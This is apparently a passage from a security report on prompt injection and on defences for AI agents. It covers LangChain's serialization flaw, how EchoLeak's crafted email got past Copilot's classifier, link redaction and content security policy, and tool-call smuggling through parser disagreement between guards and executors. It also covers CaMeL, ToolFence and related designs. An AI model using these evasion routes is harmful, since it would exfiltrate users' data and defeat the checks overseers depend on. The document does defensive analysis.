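Cyata's researcher reported the flaw on 4 December 2025, and the maintainers acknowledged it the next day. They released a fix before Christmas in langchain-core 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) dates the advisory 23 December, while Cyata gives 24 December.

The save functions now wrap any ordinary dictionary that contains the reserved key, so that the loader returns it as data. This restores the rule that load(save(d)) = d, but only for text that the repaired functions wrote. A file from elsewhere could still contain the unescaped key, so the maintainers also restricted the loader's defaults. It now creates only objects on a narrower list, does not read environment variables, and blocks the templates that can run code. Developers who need one of these features have to turn it back on, so the update breaks some existing applications.

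The first repairs were incomplete. In May 2026, the maintainers fixed a related flaw, described in GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026). Some older parts of LangChain still called the loader with the broadest list of permitted objects, and an error in checking the secret placeholder let some dictionaries bypass the new escaping.

An application was exposed to this later flaw only if it met four conditions:

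- It accepted structured data from an untrusted source.
- It did not reduce that data to a fixed, harmless form.
- It kept the nested fields in the inputs or outputs that LangChain recorded.
- It used a feature that loaded them again.

An application that converted each request to a plain string before passing it to LangChain was therefore unlikely to be exposed. Versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 fix the later flaw, while 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 fix only the original one.

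Each company also has to install the fix itself. Cyata advises checking which version of langchain-core is running, since a company may have installed it as part of another LangChain package. The JavaScript version of LangChain had a closely related flaw, CVE-2025-68665, so updating the Python version alone may not be enough.

### How EchoLeak got past three controls

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. Only people inside the organisation can use it, but anyone can email them. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how researchers at Aim Security exploited this. Their attack, listed as CVE-2025-32711, used a crafted email that took effect when Copilot retrieved it to answer an employee's question. Copilot's answer then included a web address that contained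 private data, and displaying the answer sent that data to the attacker.

"Zero-click" means the employee didn't have to click on anything in the email or the answer. The attack still depended on the employee asking Copilot a question, and on Copilot selecting the email as relevant to it.

Microsoft used an injection classifier to keep hostile emails from reaching the model. The classifier relied on those emails looking like attempts to instruct an AI system. The researchers addressed the instructions in their email to the human recipient and didn't mention Copilot or AI, and the classifier let it through. Ravia partly blames a shortage of realistic training examples. More examples might help, but the email looked ordinary, as did the office notes that beat detectors in Nasr and colleagues' experiments.

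The next control, link redaction, was meant to remove links to outside websites from Copilot's answer before the employee could click them. This could work only if the redaction code recognised every kind of link that the chat page would display. Markdown has several ways to write a link, and the code missed some of them, so the chat page displayed those links as usual. The redaction code was in effect a deny-list for syntax, and it was incomplete in the same way as a deny-list of attack phrases.

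The redaction code had the same gap for images. This made the attack more serious, because a browser normally loads an image as soon as it displays the page, whereas a link sends nothing until someone clicks it.

The last control was the browser's content security policy, which a website sends to the browser to list the domains from which the page may load images and other material. The policy blocked the researchers' own server. But it approved more than 20 domains, most of them Microsoft's, and it could prevent a leak only if no service on those domains would pass data on to an unapproved site. The researchers found one service that would do so if the employee had accepted an invitation, and then another that didn't require one. The browser contacted the approved Microsoft domain, and the service there contacted the attacker's server.

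The researchers could work on these controls one at a time. Once an email passed the classifier, they could concentrate on the redaction code. Getting past that gave them a link that worked if someone clicked it, and they then had to remove the need for a click. The three controls therefore provided less protection than one would expect from counting them.

The controls also all failed to check whether Copilot's answer would send private company data to an outsider. The classifier assessed the email's wording, the redaction code searched for particular forms of link, and the browser compared a domain with a list. The attack could therefore succeed without breaking any rule they enforced.

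The employee would have had little chance of noticing the attack. Copilot can cite the emails it uses in an answer, but the hostile email also contained an instruction to leave that citation out. As far as Ravia's team knew, a customer's administrator had no setting that could have prevented the attack.

### EchoLeak's repair and aftermath

Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, according to the timeline in *EchoLeak*. Microsoft had begun repairs by April and deployed a full fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft published the CVE record on 11 June 2025, as the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025) shows. Aim Security published its research the same day.

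No customer is known to have been harmed. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed this, and on 14 June the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded the flaw's exploitation status as "none". Outsiders must rely largely on Microsoft for this information, because Copilot runs on its servers. *EchoLeak* calls the flaw a "real-world" exploit in its title, which is accurate in that the attack worked on a commercial product, but the public evidence shows only a demonstration by researchers.

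Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3, the same score LangChain's flaw received, while the National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The two ratings again differed on whether the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component. Microsoft also recorded a small effect on data integrity, while the database recorded none.

Ravia and Microsoft also classify EchoLeak differently. Ravia considers it mainly an indirect prompt injection and proposes a narrower term, "LLM scope violation", for cases where untrusted text makes a model use private data without the user's consent. On this view, the clearest warning sign was an outside email that referred to information from inside the company. Aim Security developed a product to detect such violations, so it had a commercial interest in the new category. Microsoft's record instead lists EchoLeak under a general class of flaws where a program fails to neutralise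 special elements in output that another component uses, which is close to OWASP's category of improper output handling.

Each description fits part of the attack, since the email had to mislead Copilot and the answer had to make a browser send data. Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products, and attributes such attacks to a combination of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. This suggests judging a repair by whether it removes at least one of the three, because the theft needs all of them, whatever category the flaw belongs to.

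After the 2025 repair, researchers at the security company Varonis found another way to get data out of Copilot, this time through its enterprise search. The attack, called SearchLeak, combined a prompt-injection flaw with two familiar kinds of web flaw, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026). Unlike EchoLeak, it required the victim to click a link. The link led to a genuine Microsoft domain, so ordinary phishing filters were unlikely to flag it.

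Microsoft's advisory *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (4 June 2026) classifies SearchLeak as command injection, another failure to neutralise special elements. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* reports that Microsoft again fixed the flaw on its own servers, and that Varonis had demonstrated the attack but had not observed anyone using it.

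### What detection could have stopped

| | LangChain | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax involved | A reserved key in saved data | Markdown links and images |
| Program that acted on it | The object loader | The chat page and the browser |
| What an injection detector might catch | Text meant to steer the model's response | The hostile email |
| What it would miss | Data that reaches the loader without passing through a model | An email that reads like ordinary business |
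| Who has to install the repair | Each company that uses LangChain | Microsoft |

A better classifier could have blocked the researchers' email and so prevented the rest of the EchoLeak attack. But adaptive tests of other classifiers give little reason to think Microsoft's would have stopped a persistent attacker for long.

Detection could do less to protect LangChain. In several of the vulnerable uses, the data could come from a stored document, a cache or a user's request without any model writing it. Such data needn't contain an instruction in ordinary language, so a classifier trained on hostile instructions would have little to detect. A developer could search for the reserved key instead, but LangChain's own saved objects contain it too, and the saved text no longer shows whether a particular key came from LangChain or from someone's data. The escape belongs in the save function because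 LangChain's objects and ordinary dictionaries arrive there as different types and can still be distinguished.

The LangChain repair resembles a parameterised query. Wherever the escaping works correctly, the loader returns a dictionary even if an attacker has put the reserved key in it. This holds however persuasive the hostile email was and whether or not a detector noticed it. The guarantee doesn't cover data that bypasses the escaping, as the May 2026 flaw shows.

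EchoLeak had no equally simple fix, because removing all links and images from Copilot's answers would have made the product less useful. The public CVE record describes the flaw in one sentence and doesn't explain the fix. According to the paper *EchoLeak*, recent changes to Copilot strip embedded images and the overlooked kinds of link from incoming outside content, and Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to restrict external communications in some contexts.

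Removing particular kinds of link from incoming emails works only if the list of kinds is complete, which was also the weakness of the original redaction. It also leaves Copilot's answer unfiltered, and the browser acts on that answer, where a misled model could write a link that appeared nowhere in its source. Restricting which outside addresses the chat page can contact, directly or through another service, is a stronger defence because it doesn't depend on how the model wrote the link.

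One way to compare these measures is to assume that the hostile text has already misled the model. If Dana's company has a classifier that catches 95 of 100 hostile emails but has not repaired the display code, each of the other five could still send her data out. Repairing the code would block that route, although those five emails could still make the assistant give her a false answer.

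## When a guard and a tool read the same call differently

When Dana asks her assistant to accept the caterer's invitation, the model writes a tool call that names the reply tool and lists arguments such as the recipient and the text. Many systems have a guard that approves or denies each call before an executor carries it out. The guard may be a set of rules in a gateway, a filter that looks for confidential data, a model judge, or Dana herself clicking "approve". It protects her only if the executor runs the call that the guard approved, but the two can interpret identical text as different calls.

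### Why several programs parse one call

The model usually writes a tool call's arguments in JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) traces how other software then processes that text. The model provider's software turns it into a tool-call object, which a gateway may translate into another provider's format. The developer's framework parses the arguments again, often to check them against the tool's schema, which lists the fields the tool accepts. The guard parses them to apply its policy and logs its decision. The executor then parses them to get the values it needs, which it may insert into a command or a database query that another program will parse.

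Different teams write the guard and the tool, often in different programming languages with their own JSON parsers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a company put one supplier's guard in front of another supplier's tool.

Calls can change along this route even without an attacker. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed commands that coding agents had issued during ordinary work at a company. On Windows, the Bash tool in Anthropic's Claude Code changed 12.0% of the commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text. It changed none in the Linux tests. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong command ran without any reported error 80.7% of the time. All ten agent programs in the study changed at least one call on some system.

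These were accidents, mostly due to the way Windows passes text between programs. But a guard that checked a command before it changed would have approved a different command from the one that ran.

### One approval, two calls

Parser disagreement occurs when two programs read the same bytes as different data. The JSON standard makes this possible because it only recommends, with the wording "SHOULD be unique", that field names in an object not repeat. If a name appears twice, some parsers keep the first value, some keep the last, and others reject the whole object.

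Suppose a call to Dana's reply tool has two recipient fields, one naming a colleague and the other an outsider. If the guard keeps the colleague's name and the executor keeps the outsider's, the guard approves a harmless reply to the colleague and the executor sends the reply to the outsider, even though neither program has malfunctioned.

```
              +--> guard's parser -----> call A --> approved and logged
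same bytes ---|
              +--> executor's parser --> call B --> carried out
```

For bytes b, let G(b) be the call the guard reads and E(b) the call the executor reads. The approval covers the action only if

G(b) = E(b)

Testing the guard or the tool alone can't show whether they read a call the same way, because the fault comes from combining them. An administrator who checks the log later won't see the mismatch either, because the log records G(b), the guard's reading, which is an approved reply to a colleague.

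Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz call the attack tool-call smuggling. The name comes from web request smuggling, an older attack in which two servers place the end of the same request at different points.

Repeated fields are only one reason a guard and a tool can read the same call differently. Each program must also find the end of the call, decode its characters, give each value a type, apply the schema, and match the call to its ID. The researchers found that programs can differ at each of these steps.

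### How often the parsers disagreed

The researchers gave identical inputs to twelve parsers, eleven of them in deployed form, and compared the results. In 43 of the 55 possible pairs among those eleven, the two parsers' results differed on at least one of 22 inputs with repeated or disguised fields. A disguised field has a name that some parsers treat as equivalent to an expected name and others treat as a separate field. On ordinary inputs, the results matched in every pair.

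The 43 pairs show that disagreement is easy to find, but not that 78% of deployed systems have it. The eleven parsers include three configurations of one Python parser and two versions of one Go library, and nobody knows how often companies combine any particular two as guard and executor. Two official MCP development kits agreed on all 22 inputs. On a separate set that tested numbers and other types, at least one kit accepted 22 inputs, and the other rejected 21 of those. A rejection usually just stops the call, which is inconvenient but much less serious than running the wrong one.

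Differences also arise from the schemas that tools publish. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz collected 4,693 distinct schemas from 106 public MCP servers, including the 100 most used in one registry. They found that 558 (11.9%) produced different arguments or verdicts depending on which component processed the call.

All but 17 of the 558 cases came from default values. A schema can specify a value for a field that the model leaves out, but some components fill it in and others don't. Models often omit such fields, so the guard and the executor can end up with different arguments for the same call with no attacker involved. This is harmless unless the missing value affects the guard's decision. For example, if the reply tool copies in the whole team by default, a guard that doesn't fill in defaults would approve a reply to one person, and the tool would send it to the whole team.

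More worryingly, every schema in the survey accepted undeclared fields at the top level. A guard that checks only the declared fields can therefore approve a call with an extra argument it never examined. Whether the extra argument has any effect depends on the software behind the guard. The official MCP kits drop undeclared fields, but some gateways forward them.

### What the attacker has to control

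A disagreement becomes an attack only if the attacker can get suitable text to both parsers. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested several attacker positions separately.

| What the attacker controls | Result |
|---|---|
| The call in transit, for example through a compromised gateway | Three attacks ran calls that the guard had not approved |
| Content the model reads, such as an email | No repeated or disguised field appeared in the call itself, but models copied such fields into JSON text inside an argument |
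| A tool's schema and some content the model reads | Models put user data into a field that the attacker had added |

The attacker, who controlled the call in transit, cancelled another customer's reservation, created a file whose name the guard was set to block, and added an argument to a shell command. Each time, the log showed only the approved call. The researchers used real parsers and executors but wrote the guards' policies themselves. In the shell case, they reproduced how gateways forward calls, having read those gateways' source code.

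Controlling the call in transit gives an attacker a lot of power, and the caterer doesn't have that control. Someone who controls a gateway could also rewrite calls openly, but a guard behind the gateway could then deny the altered call. Smuggling gets the call past that guard. An injection detector wouldn't help, because the attack contains no instruction for the model to follow and the model has behaved correctly.

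An outsider who can only send an email must rely on the model to copy the necessary text into a call. Researchers tested ten models with documents that asked for exact copying, and saw none write a repeated or disguised field directly into a call. For seven of the models, they received output that other software had already parsed, which could have hidden a repeated field. For the other three, they could read the raw text and found no such field in those 75 trials or in 120 more with different wording.

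The attack also failed to create the blocked file when a model had to write the call. In the 100 calls that included the attacker's file name, the models either spelled the name plainly, so the guard denied the call, or wrote a harmless variant.

Models copied much more faithfully when a tool expected a settings object as JSON text inside one of its arguments. They kept one kind of disguised field in 82 of 84 calls, and when the researchers replayed the copied text, a guard and an executor read it differently all 82 times. But the researchers had asked the models for an exact copy, and only 24 of the 5,778 surveyed tools were described as taking such text. A developer whose tool does take JSON text in an argument should still assume that text from an outsider's email can reach the second parser that reads that argument.

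In the last position, the attacker's server impersonates a familiar tool but adds one field to its schema, and a note that the model reads describes what to put there. The user's workstation name reached the attacker through that field in 29 of 30 trials, and in 23 of 30 when the user's requests were more neutral. The guard used the real tool's schema, so it neither checked nor logged the added field. The two programs parse the text the same way but have different lists of the tool's fields.

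### Disclosed flaws in tool-call software

Several disclosed flaws show the same problem in deployed software. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-27896* (February 2026) describes one in the official MCP development kit for Go, which ignored letter case when matching field names, although the protocol requires exact names. A program that inspected messages for the exact names could therefore miss a field the kit would accept. According to MITRE's *MCP Go SDK Vulnerable to Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had recorded no exploitation as of 26 February. The record also lists several Red Hat products as affected.

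The maintainers fixed this flaw in version 1.3.1 by switching to another JSON parser, which introduced a new disagreement. OSV's *Improper handling of null Unicode character* (2026) explains that the new parser ignored an invisible null character at the end of a field name, so it treated names with and without it as the same. Version 1.4.1 fixed that in March. Replacing a parser can remove a known disagreement without ensuring that the new parser agrees with every other program that reads the call.

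Envoy AI Gateway, which passes calls between agents and tools, had a more direct flaw. It read a field that a standards-compliant program would ignore, then wrote the field's value into a new, valid call and forwarded that. An earlier check could therefore have approved a call that the gateway then replaced. GitLab's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (2026) rates the flaw only 3.7 out of 10, partly because an attack would be complex. That seems low for a company that relies on an earlier check to keep agents away from sensitive tools. Version 0.6.0 fixes the flaw.

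Shell commands have a more complicated syntax than JSON, so a guard has more opportunities to misread them. Claude Code asks the user to confirm risky commands, but errors in how it parsed commands let some run without confirmation. NVD's *CVE-2025-54795* describes one such flaw, and NVD's *CVE-2025-58764* describes another that remained until version 1.0.105. To exploit either flaw, an attacker only had to get untrusted content into the model's context, which is much easier than taking over a gateway. The problem is common in other agents too. The Hacker News' *GuardFall Exposes Open-Source AI Coding Agents to Decades-Old Shell Injection Risks* (2026) reports that the security firm Adversa AI got past the command checks in ten of eleven open-source agents.

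### The same action in another form

A guard can also receive the right action and judge it differently because of how it is written. Developers usually test guards on neat JSON calls, but coding agents often write the same action as a line of Python or a shell command. In *TOOLROSETTA*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested whether this affects the verdict by using ordinary code to rewrite 1,938 actions from two benchmarks. They parsed each result back to confirm that the tool and its arguments had not changed, and they kept the user's request and the earlier conversation the same.

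Four of the five specialised guards became much more likely to block harmless actions when these were written as shell commands. The table gives the results on AgentDojo, with changes in percentage points from the same guard's results on the original actions.

| Guard | Original false-positive rate | Change in false-positive rate | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 | +6.6 |
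| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 | +6.2 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 | 0.0 |
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 | +34.9 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 | 0.0 |

The increases of 21 to 47 points are in the false-positive rate, not in missed attacks. Recall also rose for three of the guards, but usually by much less. TS-Guard therefore became worse at distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones, not just more cautious. General-purpose models used as guards were mostly stable, and neither of the two frontier models' error rates moved by more than 3.4 points.

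ShieldAgent, AgentDoG and Safiron judge whole plans or sequences of actions, so the researchers had to adapt them to judge single steps. These three guards already performed poorly before the rewriting. The fairest comparison is between TS-Guard and StepGuard, which were both built to judge single steps. The rewriting affected one considerably and the other hardly at all, so the weakness isn't inherent in small specialised guards. StepGuard's training included different actions in the same context, which may have helped, but Demirkiran and Ernstberger say five guards are too few to identify the cause.

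A parser of about forty lines converted the rewritten actions back to their original form and restored the original verdicts. The verdicts were bound to match because the guard then received exactly the same input as before. Such a parser would not work for arbitrary shell commands, which can contain loops, variables and calls to other programs. But for an agent that writes simple calls as code, the conversion takes little work and gives the guard actions in the form its developers tested.

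### Parse once and run what was approved

Stricter validation did almost nothing to fix parser disagreement in Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz's tests, which tried 7,412 crafted inputs against several defences. The table shows how many of those inputs triggered the attacker's action with one combination of guard and executor.

| Defence | Inputs that ran the attacker's action |
|---|---|
| None | 361 |
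| Strict validation against the schema | 352 |
| Guard parses once but forwards the original text | 361 |
| Guard and executor share one parsed call | 0 |

Strict validation failed because the crafted calls were valid under the schema and the executor still parsed the original text itself. A validator can confirm that the guard's reading, G(b), is an acceptable call without showing that the executor's reading, E(b), is the same call. Forcing the model to write only valid calls also doesn't control what a gateway does to them afterwards.

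Comparing the results of two parsers helped in some cases. But the executor may use a third parser, or it may parse the call differently even when the two parsers agree.

In the repair that worked, a program parses the call once, including any JSON text inside its arguments, keeps only the fields in the approved schema, and fills in the defaults. The guard checks the resulting object, and the executor runs that same object. If Dana's guard reads the colleague's name, the executor never receives the original text with the outsider's name in it, so the executor's reading, E(b), is the same as the guard's, G(b), by design.

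This is easy when the guard and the executor are parts of one program. If they run separately, the guard has to send the approved call as text, and the executor has to parse it again. The guard should then write the call in a canonical form, in which each field appears once and each value can be written in only one way. It should also add a seal, a code computed with a key that it shares with the executor, so that the executor can detect any change. The seal also covers the call's ID, so an approval for one call can't authorise another.

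This shared parse let through none of the 7,412 inputs in any of the six combinations the researchers tested. About 7,050 of those inputs had also failed against the undefended system in the table, so removing parts of the repair gives better evidence of its effect. When the researchers kept undeclared fields, 48 inputs got through on one executor. When they left the JSON text inside arguments unparsed, up to 148 did. The repair blocked none of 1,120 ordinary calls written by commercial models.

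The repair requires the operator to mark which arguments contain JSON text, because no schema in the survey did so. The researchers' version doesn't check types or handle schemas that offer alternative sets of fields. The approved schema must also be trustworthy, because the repair would keep any field an attacker had added to it. When the guard held the real tool's schema, the repair removed the impersonating server's extra field and no user data leaked. The attacker's server then rejected the call because the field was missing, so the failure was at least visible.

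Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the accidental changes. Adding more quotation marks or escapes often moved the problem to the next parser, and repaired only 3 of 30 faults that the team introduced. Their own repair sends the command by a route the faulty program doesn't parse, such as a file, and rejects any command it can't deliver intact.

The same principle applies when a person or a model approves the action. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a gateway that converts each call to a canonical form, generates the approval message from it, and runs only the stored version. They tested the message on 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when the agent described its own action and 98% when the gateway generated the description. The models also refused 16% of harmless but unusual requests, mostly because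 of a flaw in the test materials. The study included no human approvers, so it doesn't show how often Dana would notice an extra recipient, but she would at least see the recipients the executor would use.

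## Controls that do not depend on recognising an attack

When a guard and an executor share one parsed call, the executor runs exactly what the guard approved, but the guard may still have been wrong to approve it. If a model makes that decision, a persuasive email can mislead it. A deterministic control is a rule that ordinary code enforces, so its result doesn't depend on a model's judgement. No wording in an email can create an exception to the rule, although a developer can still write the wrong rule.

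### Limiting what a missed message can do

Suppose the detector misses the caterer's message and the model follows it. Each of the six controls below would change what happens next.

| Control | Effect on the misled model's output | What the caterer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Escaping for the program that receives the text | The summary page shows a planted link or script as plain characters | Make the summary false |
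| Safe data loading | The assistant reloads a saved summary as text, never as a new object | Leave false text in the record |
| Restricted link destinations | The page won't contact the caterer's site, so no data leaves in a web address | Use an approved site that forwards data |
| Typed fields | The reply tool accepts only "yes", "no" or "undecided" | Get a false "yes" |
| Minimal permissions | A summarising task has no reply tool, so no reply goes out | Mislead Dana, who may reply herself |
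| User confirmation | The assistant shows Dana the reply and waits | Get the reply sent if she approves it without checking |

The first three controls apply to the software that handles the output, as did the repairs to LangChain and Copilot. Web developers contained cross-site scripting in this way. As Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, they encoded output and restricted where scripts could come from, so they did not have to recognise every malicious comment.

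Typed fields work best when none accepts free text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical chatbot that records a patient's symptoms in a rigid format, which leaves no room for an instruction. If Dana's reply tool also has a field for a personal note, the caterer's words can end up in it.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also advise giving an agent no more access than the person it works for. This stops one employee from using the assistant to read another's calendar. It gives little protection against the caterer, who wants to use Dana's own access, so the developer also has to limit permissions to what each task needs.

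Code can guarantee that the user sees a confirmation prompt, but not that they answer it well. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect reviewing to be easy on a desktop and much harder through a voice assistant. Even a careful user could miss private data that an attacker has hidden in non-printing characters. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) add in *ToolFence* that people accept the vast majority of permission prompts, so asking about everything weakens the check. Exempting emails to colleagues would reduce the number of prompts, but an attacker may want to send just such an email, perhaps asking a colleague to ignore a security alert.

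### Valid values that nobody authorised

Suppose Dana asks her assistant to pay a doctor called John, and it looks up his payment address. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a similar case, in which planted text gives the attacker's email address as the doctor's. The assistant uses the right payment tool and the address has the right format, but the money goes to the attacker.

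A schema defines a set V of acceptable values, such as all well-formed email addresses. Dana's request q authorises a much smaller set, A(q), which here contains one address. The two checks on a value v are

valid: v ∈ V

authorised: v ∈ A(q)

The attacker's address passes the first check but fails the second. A developer can make the schema stricter, but rules about an address's format cannot show whose address it is.

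ToolFence tries to enforce the second check. Before the agent reads any outside content, a separate model turns the user's request into a list of permitted calls. For each sensitive argument, the list either fixes a value taken from the request or names the source that must supply it. Code then compares every proposed call with the list and counts how often the agent has used each permission, so the agent can't make the same payment twice. In one example, the user authorises a $100 payment to a company called BillPay, but planted text leads the agent to propose paying $100 to someone called Mallory. The code blocks the call because the recipient doesn't match.

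Li and colleagues report that ToolFence cut attack success on AgentDojo from 21.2% to zero when the agent used Alibaba's Qwen3-max. The agent completed 64.3% of ordinary tasks with ToolFence and 66.3% without it. On a different benchmark, attacks that unfold over many steps still succeeded 29.4% of the time, down from 76.3%.

ToolFence still depends on one model to write the list and another that can approve additions to it during the task. Its rules about sources also assume that the source is trustworthy. If Dana asks the assistant to pay whichever account appears on a bill, the account on a forged bill passes the check.

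### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, applies these ideas to the whole agent. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

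Suppose Dana asks the assistant to send Thursday's menu to her colleague Omar and gives his address. The privileged model might write:

```
email = find_email(sender="caterer", about="Thursday")
menu  = quarantined_model("Extract the lunch menu", email)
send_email(to="omar@example.com", body=menu)
```

The privileged model writes all three lines before anyone opens the caterer's email, and it never receives the email's contents. Hostile text in the email can alter the quarantined model's output and so change what the program stores as the menu, but it can't add a fourth line or change Omar's address.

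The interpreter also attaches tags to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. The menu inherits the email's tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tags and allows or denies the call. A policy might block sending private data to anyone not allowed to read it.

The tags matter more if Dana doesn't give Omar's address and the program has to find it in a message. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar example, in which the recipient's address comes from an untrusted email and is still tagged as untrusted when it reaches the sending tool. A policy can then stop the call or ask Dana, even though the address is valid.

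*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's main guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that the agent can make only the tool calls in its plan, and only trusted information determines the plan. Untrusted data can still affect which branch of the plan the agent follows. For example, if the plan is to accept invitations for Thursday and decline all others, the caterer can get Dana's agent to accept by writing "Thursday".

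CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the user's request, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the output of some tools can be trusted. If Dana pastes hostile text into her own request, the privileged model treats it as her instruction. Trust in tool descriptions may explain why Li and colleagues measured no successful attacks against CaMeL on AgentDojo, but found that 12.3% succeeded on a benchmark with instructions planted in those descriptions.

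The interpreter must also tag values correctly, and it misses some indirect influences. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no reply needed" and changes it only if the caterer's email contains a question. If there is no question, the change never runs, so the variable keeps its trusted tag even though the email determined its value. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers also demonstrated leaks through side channels. For example, an attacker may be able to learn a private fact from whether the program stops with an error.

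Policies check one call at a time, so they aren't well suited to rules about a whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires the agent to resolve or escalate every incident before finishing. Their extension checks such rules against the program before it runs.

CaMeL doesn't try to prevent false text. If the caterer's email makes the quarantined model report the wrong menu, Omar receives the wrong menu.

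### What CaMeL costs, and where its guarantee stops

Published measurements of the trade-off vary widely. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, list CaMeL's published results with GPT-4o, while Li and colleagues ran CaMeL themselves. All figures below are for AgentDojo.

| Figures from | Agent's model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
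|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's developers, via Narisetty and colleagues | o3 | 84% | 77% |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | GPT-4o | 83% | 54% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-max | 66% | 43% |

The o3 figures come from tasks under attack and the others from tasks without attacks, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, the loss seems to shrink as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that several agents share. Giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

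Most of the failures happened because the privileged model had to plan the task before receiving any data. If a file refers to a second file, an ordinary agent can open that one too, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already provided for it. Developers also have to document the format of every tool's output in advance, because the privileged model must write code to handle output it never receives. On the tasks that Li and colleagues timed, CaMeL took about 13 times as long as an undefended agent.

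The guarantee also covers only one agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the same data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both kept to their plans, but the coordinator copied the summary into its written request to the third agent, which sends notifications. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as trusted, including the planted instruction, and added the email to its plan.

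The repair sends instructions and data through separate channels, and code rejects any instruction that contains text derived from a tool. The team tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attack cases for each of five models. Average attack success was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0% with the repair. The attacks were static, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no defence, so the 0% result isn't strong evidence on its own. The attacks that beat the separate CaMeLs are more informative, because all of them had crossed from one agent to another, which is the route the repair closes.

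### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They recommend building agents for particular jobs and designing them so that once a model has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six ways to do this.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
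|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Almost nothing through outside data |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about that document |
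| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and handles the quarantined model's results without seeing them | Falsify those results |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Change the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's words before the model writes its answer | Affect the step that comes before the removal |

The first five protect against hostile documents, and the sixth against a hostile user. In an example of the sixth, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to obtain a huge discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database search, and the system deletes the customer's message before the model writes the quote.

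The action selector gives the strongest protection but makes the assistant the least useful. It could open Dana's calendar, but it couldn't summarise an email. Map-reduce lets the assistant do more. If Dana asks for all of this month's invoices, one model checks each file and answers yes or no, so the worst a hostile file can cause is to be wrongly counted as an invoice.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect fixed plans to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because outsiders' messages should rarely determine which actions it takes. They describe this loss but don't measure it, and they assume that the model can write a sufficiently flexible plan. CaMeL's results on AgentDojo, which includes many email and calendar tasks, show that models often couldn't write one.

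Some requests don't fit a fixed plan well. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of asking an assistant to read an email and add any meeting it proposes to the calendar. Here the user wants an outsider's text to cause an action. A plan can include the calendar entry as a possible step, but the outsider then decides whether the entry is made and what it contains. Designers usually ask the user to approve the entry, which brings back the problem of people approving too readily.

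A fixed plan is also unsafe if an attacker can misuse the tools it allows. In a case study of a file assistant, the plan allows two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An attacker could still plant an instruction to find confidential files and move them to a public drive. To prevent this, the plan would have to fix the folders as well as the commands.

### Passing on only the data a task needs

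Developers can also limit how much of an outsider's text reaches the agent. If Dana's assistant needs only the time of Thursday's lunch, there is no reason to give it the rest of the caterer's email.

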